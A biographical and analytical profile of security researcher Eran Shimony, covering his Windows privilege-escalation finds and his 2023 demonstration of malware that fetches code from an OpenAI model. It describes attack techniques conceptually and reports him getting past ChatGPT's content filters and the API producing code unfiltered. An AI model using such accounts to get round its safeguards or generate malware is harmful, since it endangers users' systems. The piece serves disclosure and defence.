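# Eran Shimony: Windows vulnerability researcher and commentator on AI threats

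## Who is Eran Shimony, and what does the public record show?

Eran Shimony is an Israeli security researcher who worked for years at CyberArk Labs, the research group of a security company. He became known there for finding flaws in Windows, hardware drivers and antivirus programs. He reached a wider public in January 2023, when he and his colleague Omer Tsarfati published a demonstration of malware (software designed to cause harm) that fetched parts of its code from an OpenAI language model. A language model is an AI system trained on text to generate text or program code on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released weeks earlier, runs on one. Since then, his talks and articles have mostly been about the security of these models.

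Shimony is a vulnerability researcher. He looks for flaws that let someone do what the software should forbid, and tries to find them before criminals do. In *Hacking ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of CyberArk's podcast, he described his goal as finding "zero-days", meaning flaws that nobody has yet disclosed. Most of the flaws he has found allow privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a computer than one's account should have. For example, an attacker who tricks an office worker into opening a malicious attachment gets that worker's rights, which are limited on a well-run network. A privilege escalation flaw then lets the attacker take control of the whole machine.

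A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the vendor in private and keeps quiet until a fix is ready. This is called disclosure. The vendor checks the report, repairs the software and publishes an advisory, often thanking the finder and sometimes paying a cash reward. The flaw usually also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number in a public catalogue, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw.

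The process can take months. In one recent case, involving CyberArk's own software, the timeline in Zero Day Initiative's *CyberArk Endpoint Privilege Management Improper Privilege Management Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) starts on 12 September 2025, and the advisory came out almost five months later, on 3 February 2026. The fix is in version 25.12 of the product. A CVE is decent evidence that a flaw was real and that someone reported it, but much weaker evidence of skill, because trivial and brilliant finds get the same kind of number.

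### CyberArk and its Labs

CyberArk sells identity security, the industry's term for software that tracks which people, programs and AI agents can get into which systems and limits the most powerful accounts. In *Securing Every Identity in the Age of AI*, Peretz Regev (2026) writes that companies should grant access only when someone needs it and remove it automatically afterwards. CyberArk describes its Labs as a team of "white hat" hackers (people who break into systems to help defend them), intelligence experts and security leaders. The team studies what attackers do once they have got in.

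Shimony specialises in privilege escalation, which is very close to the problem that CyberArk's products exist to contain. Asked why his topic mattered, he told the organisers of the Austrian security conference DeepSec (2019) that security products are "very permissive regarding privileged users", so an attacker with high privileges can do more or less anything. He may well be right, but CyberArk sells control over privileged accounts, so it also gains when the public hears how easily attackers obtain them. That interest matters here because most of the sources on Shimony are CyberArk's own blog, podcast and list of advisories.

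Conference biographies are not much more independent, since speakers usually supply them. The strongest outside evidence is the vendors' acknowledgements, because Microsoft and Intel have little reason to credit a CyberArk employee with finding a flaw that does not exist.

### Titles and talks

Shimony was presumably working at CyberArk Labs by 12 June 2019, the date its list of advisories gives for his earliest dated find, a flaw in Huawei's program HiSuite. HITB's *Eran Shimony*, a 2020 speaker biography for the Hack In The Box conference, describes him as a "security researcher" with years of experience in malware analysis and vulnerability research. The Swedish conference SEC-T used the same title for him in 2021.

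By January 2023 he was a "principal security researcher". The host of CyberArk's podcast introduced him that way in an episode recorded the week the malware demonstration appeared and released on 1 February. HITB's *Eran Shimony* (2023), dated 10 February, gives the same title, as does the biography beside Shimony and Cherp's *FuzzyAI*, the abstract of a talk from April 2024. In CyberArk's *AI Gone Rogue* (2025), a podcast episode of 12 February 2025, his title is "principal cyber researcher".

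"Principal" is a senior grade at most technology companies, so Shimony was probably promoted between the 2021 conference and January 2023. The later switch from "security" to "cyber" looks like only a change of wording.

His talks need more care, because speaker biographies tend to list conferences without years or subjects. Organisers' pages list some of his appearances. For example, HITB's *Eran Shimony* page for its 2023 Amsterdam conference lists him on Track 1 at noon on 21 April, and Insomni'hack's *Talks 2024* (2024), the programme of a Swiss conference, lists him in a morning slot with his CyberArk colleague Mark Cherp.

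The evidence that Shimony has spoken at Black Hat, a well-known security conference, is incomplete. He said on the podcast in February 2025 that "we" would present updates to FuzzyAI, his team's tool for testing language models, at Black Hat Asia in Singapore that April. A penetration tester who attended, 小栗 (2025), reported on the tool and a demonstration of it in *【Black Hat Asia 2025】LLMセキュリティ評価ツール「FuzzyAI」の可能性と限界*. The presentation therefore seems to have gone ahead, but Shimony's own part in it is inferred from his announcement.

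| Year | Conference | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | DeepSec, Vienna | "30 CVEs in 30 Days": an automated search for flaws in Windows installers, updaters and services | Organiser's announcement and interview |
| 2020 | HITB | Not stated | Organiser's speaker page |
| 2021 | SEC-T, Sweden | "My Fuzzy Driver", with Mark Cherp: finding bugs in drivers | Programme |
| 2023 | HITB, Amsterdam | Not stated | Organiser's speaker page, with date and time |
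| 2024 | Insomni'hack, Switzerland | "FuzzyAI: Attacking LLMs with Coverage-Guided Fuzzing", with Mark Cherp | Programme |
| 2025 | Black Hat Asia, Singapore | FuzzyAI | His own announcement for the team; an attendee's report on the tool |
| No year | RSA Conference, No Hat, Nullcon | Not stated | Biographies only |

Shimony's 2023 biography lists RSA and No Hat, and his 2024 biography lists RSA and Nullcon. There is no particular reason to doubt these three conferences, which appear in the last row, but a biography alone can't show when he spoke or on what topic.

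In his dated work, Shimony was looking for simple logical mistakes in Windows software in 2019, bugs in drivers in 2021, and ways to make language models misbehave by 2024. In their 2024 abstract, Shimony and Cherp describe the move from traditional vulnerability research to attacks on language models as a deliberate turn by the whole team.

### How many vulnerabilities?

Sources differ on how many vulnerabilities Shimony has found. On the podcast in early 2023, he said he had "more than, I think 100 CVEs" to his name. HITB credited him with "several dozens" of acknowledged vulnerabilities in 2020, and the figure in his 2023 and 2024 biographies was still "several dozen".

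The advisory list from CyberArk Labs makes it possible to check. It runs to the end of 2022 and has about 130 rows, one for each flaw and product. Shimony's name is in 68 of them, a little over half, and five of those rows credit a colleague as well. Several rows repeat a number, however. One Dell CVE fills three rows because the same flaw turned up in three sets of Dell software. Without the repeats, 63 distinct identifiers remain: 61 CVEs and two numbers from Samsung's own numbering scheme. By vendor and by the year in the identifier, they divide like this:

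| Vendor | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Dell | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Lenovo | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Kaspersky | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Adobe | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Huawei | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| LG | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Samsung | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Trend Micro | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| McAfee | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Realtek | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten others, one each | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
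| **All** | **29** | **28** | **6** | **63** |

So "several dozen" is right, and "more than 100" would need about forty more CVEs from somewhere. Where could they come from?

New finds account for little, if any, of this. The last entry in the list dates from 29 December 2022, and Shimony was speaking only a few weeks later, in January 2023. The list also has no 2022 entry under his name, although his colleagues have more than twenty that year.

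Earlier work is a more likely explanation for the gap. CyberArk Labs lists only flaws its own group discovered, and his biographies mention years of experience that must have begun before his first entry in June 2019. If he reported flaws in a previous job, they would count towards his total but not appear on the list.

The list may also be incomplete. Whoever kept it did so rather casually. Microsoft and McAfee both appear misspelled, and one vulnerable HP program is listed as "Don'tRemeber.exe". Casual record-keeping could explain a few missing rows, but forty would be surprising.

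People also count CVEs loosely. A researcher may count each vulnerable product separately, while the vendor issues one CVE for all of them, or fixes the flaw quietly and issues none. There was a similar gap in 2019, when Shimony called his talk "30 CVEs in 30 Days" but told DeepSec that the real number of vulnerabilities was "more like 60". The list has 29 identifiers from that year. Some of the other finds probably received their numbers in 2020, and others may never have received one. If he meant vulnerabilities when he said "CVEs" on the podcast, a total above 100 is quite believable.

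He said "I think" when he gave the higher number in conversation, so it would be unfair to hold him to it too strictly. His word is the only source for that number. Outsiders can check the figure of 63, which is best treated as a minimum.

Even 63 is a lot for about two years, though it reflects a productive method more than 63 separate insights. All but six of the identifiers involve symbolic links, DLL hijacking or both. In a symbolic link attack, the attacker redirects a privileged program from one file or folder to another. In DLL hijacking, a trusted program loads a code library that the attacker has planted. Shimony had built an automated system to look for these two kinds of flaw, and he told the DeepSec organisers, with a smiley, that getting CVEs and rewards is sometimes "not that difficult". His count fell to six in 2021, as he started working on drivers, and he shares four of those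 six with Cherp.

### Where he is now

Palo Alto Networks, a larger American security firm, completed its purchase of CyberArk on 11 February 2026, paying $45 in cash and 2.2005 of its own shares for each CyberArk share. The price was $25 billion, according to Ynet's *Palo Alto Networks founder Nir Zuk steps down*, which made the deal the second-largest sale in the history of Israeli high tech. Palo Alto Networks still sells CyberArk's identity products as a separate platform and is also building them into its own products.

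It is unclear whether Shimony moved across with them. His latest known byline is on *Jailbreaking Every LLM With One Simple Click* (Shimony and Dvash, 2025), a CyberArk blog post of 1 April 2025 about getting language models to ignore their safety rules. The sale went through ten months after the post. No article, talk or job title since that post has come to light. He may have stayed on without publishing under his own name, or he may have left before or after the sale.

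The years before 2019 are also undocumented. His biographies list no university, degree or earlier employer, and give no date for his arrival at CyberArk. On the 2024 Insomni'hack page, the biography of his fellow speaker, Cherp, includes previous jobs at Microsoft and Check Point, while Shimony's has only "years of experience in malware analysis and vulnerability research". The public record doesn't show where he got that experience.

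## How did he find flaws in Windows and in security software?

Most of the flaws Shimony found come from the same mistake, which is letting a program with high privileges work on a file in a location that an ordinary user controls. The program can access protected system files that the user can't. If the user can redirect it from the harmless file to a protected one, it will do damage that the user couldn't do directly.

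Microsoft's *RedirectionGuard* (2025) gives a simple example. A Windows service keeps temporary files in its own folder and empties the folder when it finishes. An attacker replaces the folder with a redirect to where Windows keeps its system files. The next time the service cleans up, it deletes the system files instead.

Redirects are a normal part of Windows. Even the drive letter C: is a symbolic link to the real name of a disk volume, as Shimony explained in *Follow the Link* (2019). The most useful redirect for an attacker is the junction, which links one folder to another. Ordinary users can create junctions in folders they can write to, and can point them at any folder on the machine. This alone gives them no extra access, because Windows still checks their rights to the target folder. Junctions become dangerous when a program with more rights follows them.

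The usual defence is impersonation, in which a service temporarily acts with the user's rights instead of its own. Windows then blocks the service from changing a system file, as it would block the user. Developers can also keep the file in a folder that ordinary users can't change. Both defences are simple enough, but a large program accesses files in many places, and each one needs protection.

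### Earlier work and automation

Shimony did not discover this kind of attack. In *windows 10hh symbolic link mitigations*, published on the blog of Google's Project Zero, James Forshaw (2015) wrote that he had been using symbolic links for a couple of years to break out of sandboxes, the restricted environments in which browsers and document readers handle risky content. He described Microsoft's first countermeasures, which limited what a sandboxed program could do with links but did not restrict ordinary users outside a sandbox. Forshaw took this as a sign of how hard it is to change such a basic feature without breaking existing software.

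Four years later, Shimony was working in the gap Microsoft had left. He used Forshaw's tools and credited him in his first post on the subject.

He mainly added automation. Ichanea, the testing system behind his DeepSec talk, targeted installers, update programs and services because these often run with high privileges. *Breaking Barriers and Assumptions* (DePlante and Zubrisky, 2024) describes a similar search by hand, in which a researcher records a privileged program's file operations, picks out those in places a standard user can reach, and tests whether the program checks for redirects before carrying them out.

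The abstract for DeepSec called the method a "complementary approach to fuzzing". Fuzzing, then the most popular way to find flaws, means automatically testing a system with many varied inputs to find those that make it fail. It works best when the failure is obvious, as with a crash. A service that deletes the wrong file doesn't crash, so ordinary fuzzing can easily miss the problem.

Shimony counted "around 40 CVEs" from his research between April and July 2019. In June 2020, his *Group Policies Going Rogue* (2020) put the total at 60 vulnerabilities from a year-long project, although the HITB programme for 24 April 2020 had listed his talk as *60 CVEs in 60 Days* (2020). Perhaps he was counting only the days he spent searching, but a year is the safer figure for the project's length.

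### Windows Defender

One of the flaws Shimony found in 2019 was in Windows Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows. He looked at a helper program that unpacks and checks Defender's updates. It runs as SYSTEM, an account reserved for Windows' core processes that has more power than an administrator. While running, the program wrote and then deleted a small text file in the user's own temporary folder. According to Microsoft's documentation, this happened three times a day, but Shimony saw it about five times a day on his machine.

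The user controlled that folder and could redirect the deletion to almost any file on the disk. Deleting a driver that Windows needs at start-up, for example, would stop the computer from booting. Shimony wrote that the flaw affected every machine running Windows 7 or later, which he estimated at hundreds of millions.

He acknowledged that he could make the helper create a file in a protected place but couldn't get full control over it, so he could not use it to plant malicious code. Going from deletion to administrator rights "would prove to be difficult" on a standard Windows installation. It might work if another program on the machine reacted badly to a missing file. He also suggested using the flaw to delete parts of security products, although earlier in the same post he had called this unreliable because most antivirus programs guard their own files. He had demonstrated a way to wreck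 a machine, with full privilege escalation possible in certain cases.

Shimony reported the flaw on 19 June 2019. Microsoft reproduced it by 8 July and patched it on 13 August as CVE-2019-1161. He had suggested either tightening the folder's permissions or making the helper impersonate the user.

### Group Policy

Two days before the Defender report, Shimony had sent Microsoft a more serious one. It concerned Group Policy, which companies use to push settings, from printers to firewall rules, to all their Windows computers. The service that applies these settings runs as SYSTEM, but it kept a copy of user-specific settings in the user's own profile folder. It did this when an administrator had applied the policy to an organisational unit, a group of users or computers within the company network.

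The developers clearly knew about the danger, since Shimony counted around twelve calls to impersonation functions in the service. He then turned to the component that writes policies to disk, listed the functions whose names suggested that they wrote or deleted files, and traced which parts of the program called them. The component called its own impersonation function in many places, but the two code paths that wrote and deleted the saved copies never did.

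An attacker needed only one such route, because impersonation protects only the operations that take place while it is switched on. Windows normally refreshes these policies about every 90 minutes, but any user can ask for an update immediately, so an attacker didn't have to wait. The flaw let an ordinary user on a company network create, change or delete protected files, which is much more than the Defender flaw allowed.

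Microsoft took almost a year to fix the flaw, CVE-2020-1317. It acknowledged the flaw in September 2019 and told Shimony that the patch was complex. In January 2020 it promised a patch for the second quarter, and it released one on 9 June.

Mar-Elia, a Group Policy specialist at the security company Semperis, examined Microsoft's fix a month later. Microsoft had moved the saved copies out of the user's profile into a folder that ordinary users can't write to. It had also moved a second file that Shimony's post didn't discuss but that looked open to the same attack. Several parts of Windows rely on these files, including the firewall and the feature that controls which applications may run. Mar-Elia could "absolutely imagine" that checking them all took a year. That is an outsider's guess, but it fits what Microsoft told Shimony in September. The Defender flaw, by comparison, involved one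 helper program and one small text file.

### The antivirus study

Antivirus programs need high privileges to inspect and remove files, so they make good targets for this kind of attack. In October 2020, Shimony's *Anti-Virus Vulnerabilities* reported that his team could exploit products from every major antivirus vendor it had tested: Avast, Avira, Check Point, F-Secure, Fortinet, Kaspersky, McAfee, Microsoft, Symantec and Trend Micro. The study was partly a collection of earlier finds, since the Microsoft flaw was the Defender one from 2019 and several others also had 2019 vulnerability numbers.

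SecurityWeek's *Researcher Finds Vulnerabilities in Products of 10 Cybersecurity Vendors* reported that all ten vendors had released patches. It also noted that RACK911 Labs had described similar attacks on antivirus products earlier that year, which makes it more plausible that the problem was widespread and not limited to the products Shimony chose.

He traced the flaws to three causes. The first was ProgramData, a Windows folder for data that doesn't belong to any one user. Any user can create a folder inside it and has full control over the new folder. McAfee's installer kept its logs in a folder there. If a user created that folder before the installation, the installer used it without changing its permissions, so the user could later redirect the installer's deletions. Shimony conceded that flaws of this type are weaker, because the attacker sometimes has to wait for someone to install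 the software.

Another cause was log files shared by programs with different rights. In Avira's software, one program ran with the user's rights and another ran as SYSTEM, and both wrote to the same log. The user's program had created the file, so the user could replace it with a redirect. Shimony called the basic result "nice but not super useful", since it only let the attacker choose where the log entries went. The flaw was more dangerous if the SYSTEM program also deleted the file or changed its permissions.

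The third cause was outdated installers. Most vendors build their installers with a ready-made toolkit. They update the product inside the package but forget to update the toolkit. Old versions of four popular toolkits allowed DLL hijacking, and every vendor Shimony tested had some software in an outdated package.

He offered developers four fixes:

- Set strict permissions on a shared folder before a privileged program uses it.
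- Impersonate the user correctly everywhere, or keep separate files for the two programs.
- Update the installation toolkit, or switch to Microsoft's MSI format, which he considered safer.
- Use the newer Windows function for loading libraries, which can restrict the search to the system folder.

Shimony thought these repairs needed "only a small touchup in the code". That seems right for most of the antivirus flaws, but the second fix can be a lot of work, as he admitted. The Group Policy flaw had just taken a long time to fix.

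### Is DLL hijacking always a vulnerability?

Windows programs keep much of their code in library files called DLLs. If a program loads a DLL by name without giving its full location, Windows searches a series of folders, normally starting with the program's own. An attacker who can put a file with the right name in a folder that Windows searches early can run their own code with the program's rights.

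Shimony and Microsoft disagreed about attacks that plant the library in the program's own folder. Microsoft's *Triaging a DLL planting vulnerability* (2018) classed these as "defense-in-depth" issues, which Microsoft would consider fixing in a future version but would not patch straight away. Microsoft promised patches for cases where a program loads a library from the current working folder, often the folder of the document a user has just opened.

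Microsoft reasoned that a properly installed program sits in a folder only administrators can change, and that anyone who can trick an administrator into putting a malicious file there can trick them into doing worse. A freshly downloaded installer, however, usually runs from the Downloads folder, which the user can write to. Microsoft saw the attack as mostly a matter of fooling people even there, because the victim must first let the malicious library into the folder and then run the installer beside it, which Microsoft advised against.

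Shimony replied that careful users do this. Someone who follows Microsoft's own advice and works from a limited account still needs administrator rights to install most software, and will probably run the installer from Downloads. He added that several vendors shared his view.

Microsoft was thinking of an outsider who must first get a file onto the machine, and its argument is reasonable against that attacker. Shimony has the better case for privilege escalation, because his attacker already controls the limited account and can put files in Downloads without fooling anyone. That attacker could also replace the installer itself, but Windows would then show a different publisher, or none, when it asked for an administrator's approval. If the attacker plants a library instead, Windows still shows the genuine publisher's name.

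Shimony's *Lazy Privilege Escalation* (2019) described a family of Dell installers that unpacked themselves into an unprotected folder and looked for libraries there first. Dell issued a CVE and a patch. Dell's *DSA-2019-065* (2019) described the danger as limited to the time when an administrator was running the installer. But Shimony pointed out that Dell's update program, SupportAssist, ran the same installers and that an ordinary user could start it, so an attacker would not need to trick an administrator. SecurityWeek reported that Dell later credited him with finding a separate DLL hijacking flaw in SupportAssist itself, which Dell rated as high severity.

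### From files to drivers

Shimony next targeted drivers, the software that connects Windows to hardware and other low-level functions. Most drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in one can give an attacker control of the whole system. He and Cherp gave a talk about drivers, "My Fuzzy Driver", in 2021.

Shimony's *Finding Bugs in Windows Drivers, Part 1* (2022) explained that a researcher can start by listing all the devices that drivers have made available and trying to open each one from an ordinary account. This typically leaves around 70 that will accept requests. The researcher then looks in the code that handles those requests for places where the driver trusts data from the user without checking it. Shimony wrote that this way of thinking had led his team to more than a dozen bugs.

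In a Realtek driver, for example, a badly handled request returned about 64 kilobytes of leftover kernel memory, which could include password data. An attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked without causing a crash. Realtek patched the driver, and the bugs received two CVEs.

Microsoft said that a bug in one of its own network drivers, which let any user crash the computer, was a "moderate severity" problem that did not justify a security update. Shimony found the response "quite amusing" and said the bug should score 7.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. But his calculation assumed a high impact on the integrity of data and some loss of confidentiality, while his own description mentioned only a crash. Without those two assumptions, the score falls to 5.5, in the medium range. Microsoft's rating was therefore defensible, though it could still have fixed the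 bug, since the repair was apparently simple.

Shimony's attitude to fuzzing had also changed by 2022. In 2019 he had presented his method as something to use alongside fuzzing. In the 2022 post he announced a second part about kAFL, a kernel fuzzing tool, which he combined with manual analysis and with inputs built to fit the format a driver expects. He timed that part for the RSA Conference in San Francisco, so the undated RSA appearance in his biographies was probably in 2022.

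### What became of redirection attacks

Attacks that redirect privileged programs continued. In July 2024, DePlante and Zubrisky reported that submissions of such flaws to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, had been "increasing rapidly" for several years. This may only mean that more people were looking, but the two also found over 20 flaws themselves.

The flaws had become harder to exploit. In earlier years an attacker often needed only to find a privileged program working in an open folder, which is roughly the search Shimony had automated. By 2024 an attacker often had to make a change in the brief moment between a program's safety check and its next action. Some developers still made basic mistakes. An antivirus program from Avast, one of the ten vendors in Shimony's study, checked for a redirect only after it had created the folder.

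Microsoft has meanwhile closed off one technique after another:

| Date | Protection | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Limits on links created by sandboxed programs | Attacks from ordinary accounts |
| March 2020 | Users can create a hard link (a second name for an existing file) only if they have write permission for that file | Junctions |
| September 2023 | Privileged programs ignore an impersonated user's own drive redirects when looking for files on the system drive | Files on other drives |
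| By 2025 | RedirectionGuard: programs that switch it on refuse to follow junctions created by ordinary users | Programs that don't switch it on, and attacks without junctions |

The 2023 change slightly complicates Shimony's advice. A service that impersonates a user can pick up that user's private drive settings, including a fake C: drive. Impersonation is still the right defence for files that belong to the user, but a service that doesn't switch it off afterwards can give attackers a new way in.

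Shimony ended his June 2020 Group Policy post by predicting that Microsoft would "probably" require administrator rights to create a junction, and that this would "prevent file-system attacks altogether". The prediction was not very bold, because Microsoft had already announced a protection against unsafe junctions at the BlueHat IL conference earlier that year. *Why Are My Junctions Not Followed?*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, reproduces the slide. When Unit 42 examined the feature in a later version of Windows 10, it was still active for only a few services, and it only recorded suspicious junctions without blocking them.

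The protection arrived in a different form from the one he expected. Ordinary users can still create junctions, but Windows now records whether an administrator created each one, and a program with RedirectionGuard switched on won't follow those created by ordinary users. Microsoft considered tighter limits on creating junctions but decided they would break too many legitimate uses. By June 2025 it had switched the protection on for three of the worst-affected services in preview versions of Windows.

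"Altogether" was too optimistic, because RedirectionGuard would not have stopped ten of the 42 path redirection flaws to which Microsoft gave CVE numbers in 2024. Those ten didn't depend on junctions. RedirectionGuard also protects only software whose developers have switched it on, and it was almost always off in the products that DePlante and Zubrisky examined.

Even Defender has remained vulnerable. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, describes BlueHammer, a flaw disclosed in April 2026 that let an attacker use a junction to redirect one of Defender's file operations into the Windows system folder. This is the same type of attack as Shimony's from 2019, but more powerful, because the attacker could replace a system program with malicious code. Microsoft patched the flaw the month it was disclosed. TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path to…*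 (2026) reports that BlueHammer and two other Defender exploits by the same researcher, Abdelhamid Naceri, were used in real attacks. In November 2026 he published another, SignDrop, which makes Defender open a log file that the attacker has prepared. An outside analyst could reproduce it only on some Windows 11 machines, and Microsoft said that Defender already blocked it.

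## What did the 2023 ChatGPT malware demonstration show?

In January 2023, Shimony and Tsarfati showed how malware could get its harmful code from a language model while running on a victim's computer. They claimed such malware would easily get past security products but published no test results to support this. Attackers have since built malware around the same basic idea, though few examples have turned up in real attacks.

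### How it came about

Shimony heard of ChatGPT on 1 December 2022, the day after its release, and started using it at once. He told CyberArk's podcast that he began by testing its limits with requests for songs, stories and code. After a few days he noticed its content filters, which are meant to stop it from giving harmful answers. He set out to get round them and succeeded. He also joined ChatGPT's Discord channel and reported some of the problems he had found.

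Shimony got the idea of asking ChatGPT for malicious code after seeing code that other people had generated with it. He already knew how to write and analyze malware. He and Tsarfati worked on the project part-time for a few weeks, and ChatGPT supplied much of the code. Shimony thought that a criminal group or a government could do more in less time.

Shimony and Tsarfati set out the method in *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware*, published on CyberArk's blog on 17 January 2023. They presented it at HITB in Amsterdam on 21 April as "ChatGPT: Please Write Me a Piece of Polymorphic Malware". By then they had named the malware ChattyCaty. Tsarfati later described it to CSO Online as an open-source project for creating polymorphic programs.

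### What polymorphic malware is

Antivirus programs have traditionally recognised malware by its signature, which may be a fingerprint of the whole file or a distinctive piece of its code. This works well against exact copies of known malware but much less well when the code changes.

Polymorphic malware keeps changing its code while its function stays the same. MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023) illustrates this with the number 2. A program can load 2 directly, add 1 and 1, or subtract 1 from 3. All three give the same result, but a signature for one version won't match the others. A long program has so many possible variations that nobody could write a signature for each.

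Polymorphic malware was decades old by 2023. One common method is to encrypt the malicious part differently in each copy. Shimony and Tsarfati covered this method and several others in *ChatGPT*, the slides for their Amsterdam talk, along with Virlock, an older polymorphic ransomware program. In the talk's abstract, HITB's *ChatGPT* (2023), they argued that polymorphic malware had been costly to develop and hard to extend with new functions, and that ChatGPT removed these difficulties.

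### The design and what was new

In their design, the program on the victim's disk contains no malicious code. While running, it requests code for a task from a language model, checks that the code works, and runs it. The model's filters did not prevent this. The program can request a different version each time, or code for a new task. Shimony said that their program could record keystrokes, encrypt files as ransomware does, insert code into other programs and survive a restart.

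The design still needed an attacker-controlled server to send the program commands and help check the code. The authors left out how the program would communicate with this server and promised more detail later.

Shimony said his malware differed from earlier examples in two ways. It kept requesting new code from the model after reaching the victim's machine, and it tested that code because it did not always work. He said hackers had previously copied pieces of code from ChatGPT into their malware before sending it out.

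The best-known earlier example came from the security company Check Point in December 2022. Its researchers showed how ChatGPT could help build a whole attack, from the phishing email to the malicious code, according to CyberScoop's *Reality check*. They used the model to prepare the attack, whereas Shimony and Tsarfati made it a working part of the malware, so Shimony's claim to novelty seems fair.

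The blog post showed parts of the design more than finished malware. Its sample program was set to display the code it received without running it, and the payload was a placeholder that did nothing. The team had more to show by April, when the talk included a demonstration.

### Did it evade security products?

Shimony and Tsarfati wrote that the malware could "easily evade security products", but they named no product and gave no detection rate. ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* reported that the malware could evade most of the products CyberArk had tested it against, but didn't name them either. When the podcast's host asked which systems they had tested the malware on, Shimony replied that it could work on every operating system, but didn't say which ones they had tested.

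This is much weaker evidence than in his 2020 antivirus study, where the vendors' patches confirmed the flaws. Here, outsiders had only CyberArk's word.

Much of the trade press repeated the claim anyway. Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Could Create Polymorphic Malware Wave, Researchers Warn* (2023) appeared the day after the post and quoted no outside expert. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Creates Polymorphic Malware* also relied on CyberArk's account. Goldman (2023), in *ChatGPT's Dark Side*, did notice that the post ended with a note saying an AI had written it. The note may have been a joke, since the abstract for the Amsterdam talk ends with a similar remark and a smiley.

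The post later makes a narrower claim, that the malware is highly evasive against products that rely on signatures. This is easier to believe, because the file on disk contains no malicious code for a signature to match. But that file, the program that fetches the code, doesn't change, so a vendor with a copy can write a signature for it even if the fetched code is different every time.

Shimony overstated the malware's stealth when he told ITPro that it runs its code "without leaving a trace in memory". A computer has to hold code in memory to run it, and some security products look for malicious code there. In the same interview he said, more accurately, that the malicious code is handled only in memory.

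SentinelOne's *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* made this point about a similar demonstration from the security company HYAS. SentinelOne sells such products, so it had an interest in reassuring customers. But HYAS's evidence was no better than CyberArk's. HYAS researcher Jeff Sims said BlackMamba had repeatedly evaded an "industry leading" product, but didn't name it.

### Was it really ChatGPT?

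The sample program in the January post queried text-davinci-003, a related OpenAI model, rather than ChatGPT. Developers could use text-davinci-003 through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, but ITPro noted that ChatGPT had no official API yet.

Shimony and Tsarfati wrote that the API "bypasses every content filter there is" and that they didn't know why. The likely explanation is that they were comparing two products, and that the one they reached through the API lacked ChatGPT's filters. Shimony said on the podcast that ChatGPT ran on "Davinci-003", which may have caused the confusion. ITPro suggested instead that they had used an unofficial, reverse-engineered version of the API, but the code in the post calls OpenAI's own software package and specifies the model.

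The missing filters were therefore poor evidence about ChatGPT. They were still a problem for defenders, because an attacker can use any model that is good enough and doesn't block the request. Price was no obstacle, since 210 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) cost half a cent, according to one of the Amsterdam slides.

### Objections

The most detailed criticism came from Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech. He had written malware before he became known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. In February 2023 he called CyberArk's claims "either misleading or false".

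One critic objected first to the word "polymorphic". He argued that real polymorphic malware rewrites itself, while this program depended on an outside service to rewrite it. Shimony used the word more loosely, for any malware that does the same thing with different code, but the difference in definition matters little.

His point about detection is more important. Modern security products also watch what a program does, and may run it in a sandbox first. Ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files however its code is written. Shimony himself explained that polymorphic code varies but "the outcome is the same", which is why changing the code does little to evade this kind of detection.

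Shimony had told the podcast that many products are based on signatures. Hutchins treated signatures as obsolete, which was also an exaggeration. In 2025, Google found attackers experimenting with a language model to disguise their code, probably to get past signatures, which suggests that signatures still matter. But a product that also watches behaviour may still catch malware that gets past them, and Shimony and Tsarfati offered no evidence that their malware would evade such a product.

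Hutchins also thought ChatGPT was too bad at programming. He told CyberScoop that he needed three hours to get one working piece of code from it, despite a decade as a malware developer. He wrote that the example in CyberArk's post didn't work, and the printed code does contain basic errors. The checking step partly addressed this problem, since the program could keep querying ChatGPT until it got usable code.

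This objection has become weaker as the models have improved. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described criminals who had a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw.

Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told CyberScoop that an attacker "has to know what exactly he wants", because a vague request for malware produces nothing very useful. This applied to his own company's demonstration as well. Shimony and Tsarfati wrote that their method took "very little effort", but they were experienced researchers. They knew what to ask for and how to fit the pieces together, whereas a beginner in early 2023 would probably have got stuck.

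Relying on an outside service creates other problems for the attacker. Hutchins pointed out that the scheme would fail if OpenAI noticed and blocked it. The connection is also visible on the victim's network. Shimony answered that the traffic doesn't look malicious, since the program is only connecting to a well-known company's service. Attackers had hidden their traffic this way before. SentinelOne mentioned Dropbox and Microsoft's cloud, and The Stack gave the example of criminals who sent commands through the workplace chat service Slack. The Stack also noted that the two researchers hadn't explained how the malware could call ChatGPT regularly without being detected.

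Shimony's advice to defenders depended on their being able to see this traffic. He considered it normal for a person to use ChatGPT in a browser, but "pretty worrisome" for some other program on the machine to contact OpenAI's servers. He advised companies to treat such contact as a red flag unless they know why it is happening. He also recommended the usual precautions, such as keeping systems up to date and isolating infected machines, but admitted that he had no clear solution.

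The advice was sensible and easy to follow in early 2023, when few office programs had a reason to contact OpenAI. It is harder to apply now that much ordinary software uses language models. A rule that covers only OpenAI would also have missed most later malware, which used other companies' models.

Finally, Hutchins objected that criminals could already do better by paying a "crypting service" to disguise their malware from modern antivirus products. Ruben Boonen, who develops attack tools for security testing at IBM, similarly said in an undated article that he had seen no demonstration of AI doing something that was impossible without it. That seems true of the 2023 demonstration. It may have made new versions of malicious code easier to produce, but criminals could already produce them.

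### Malware that queries language models since 2023

About two and a half years passed before anyone found malware using a language model in this way in a real attack. Several more examples have followed:

| Malware | Date found or reported | What the model provides | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
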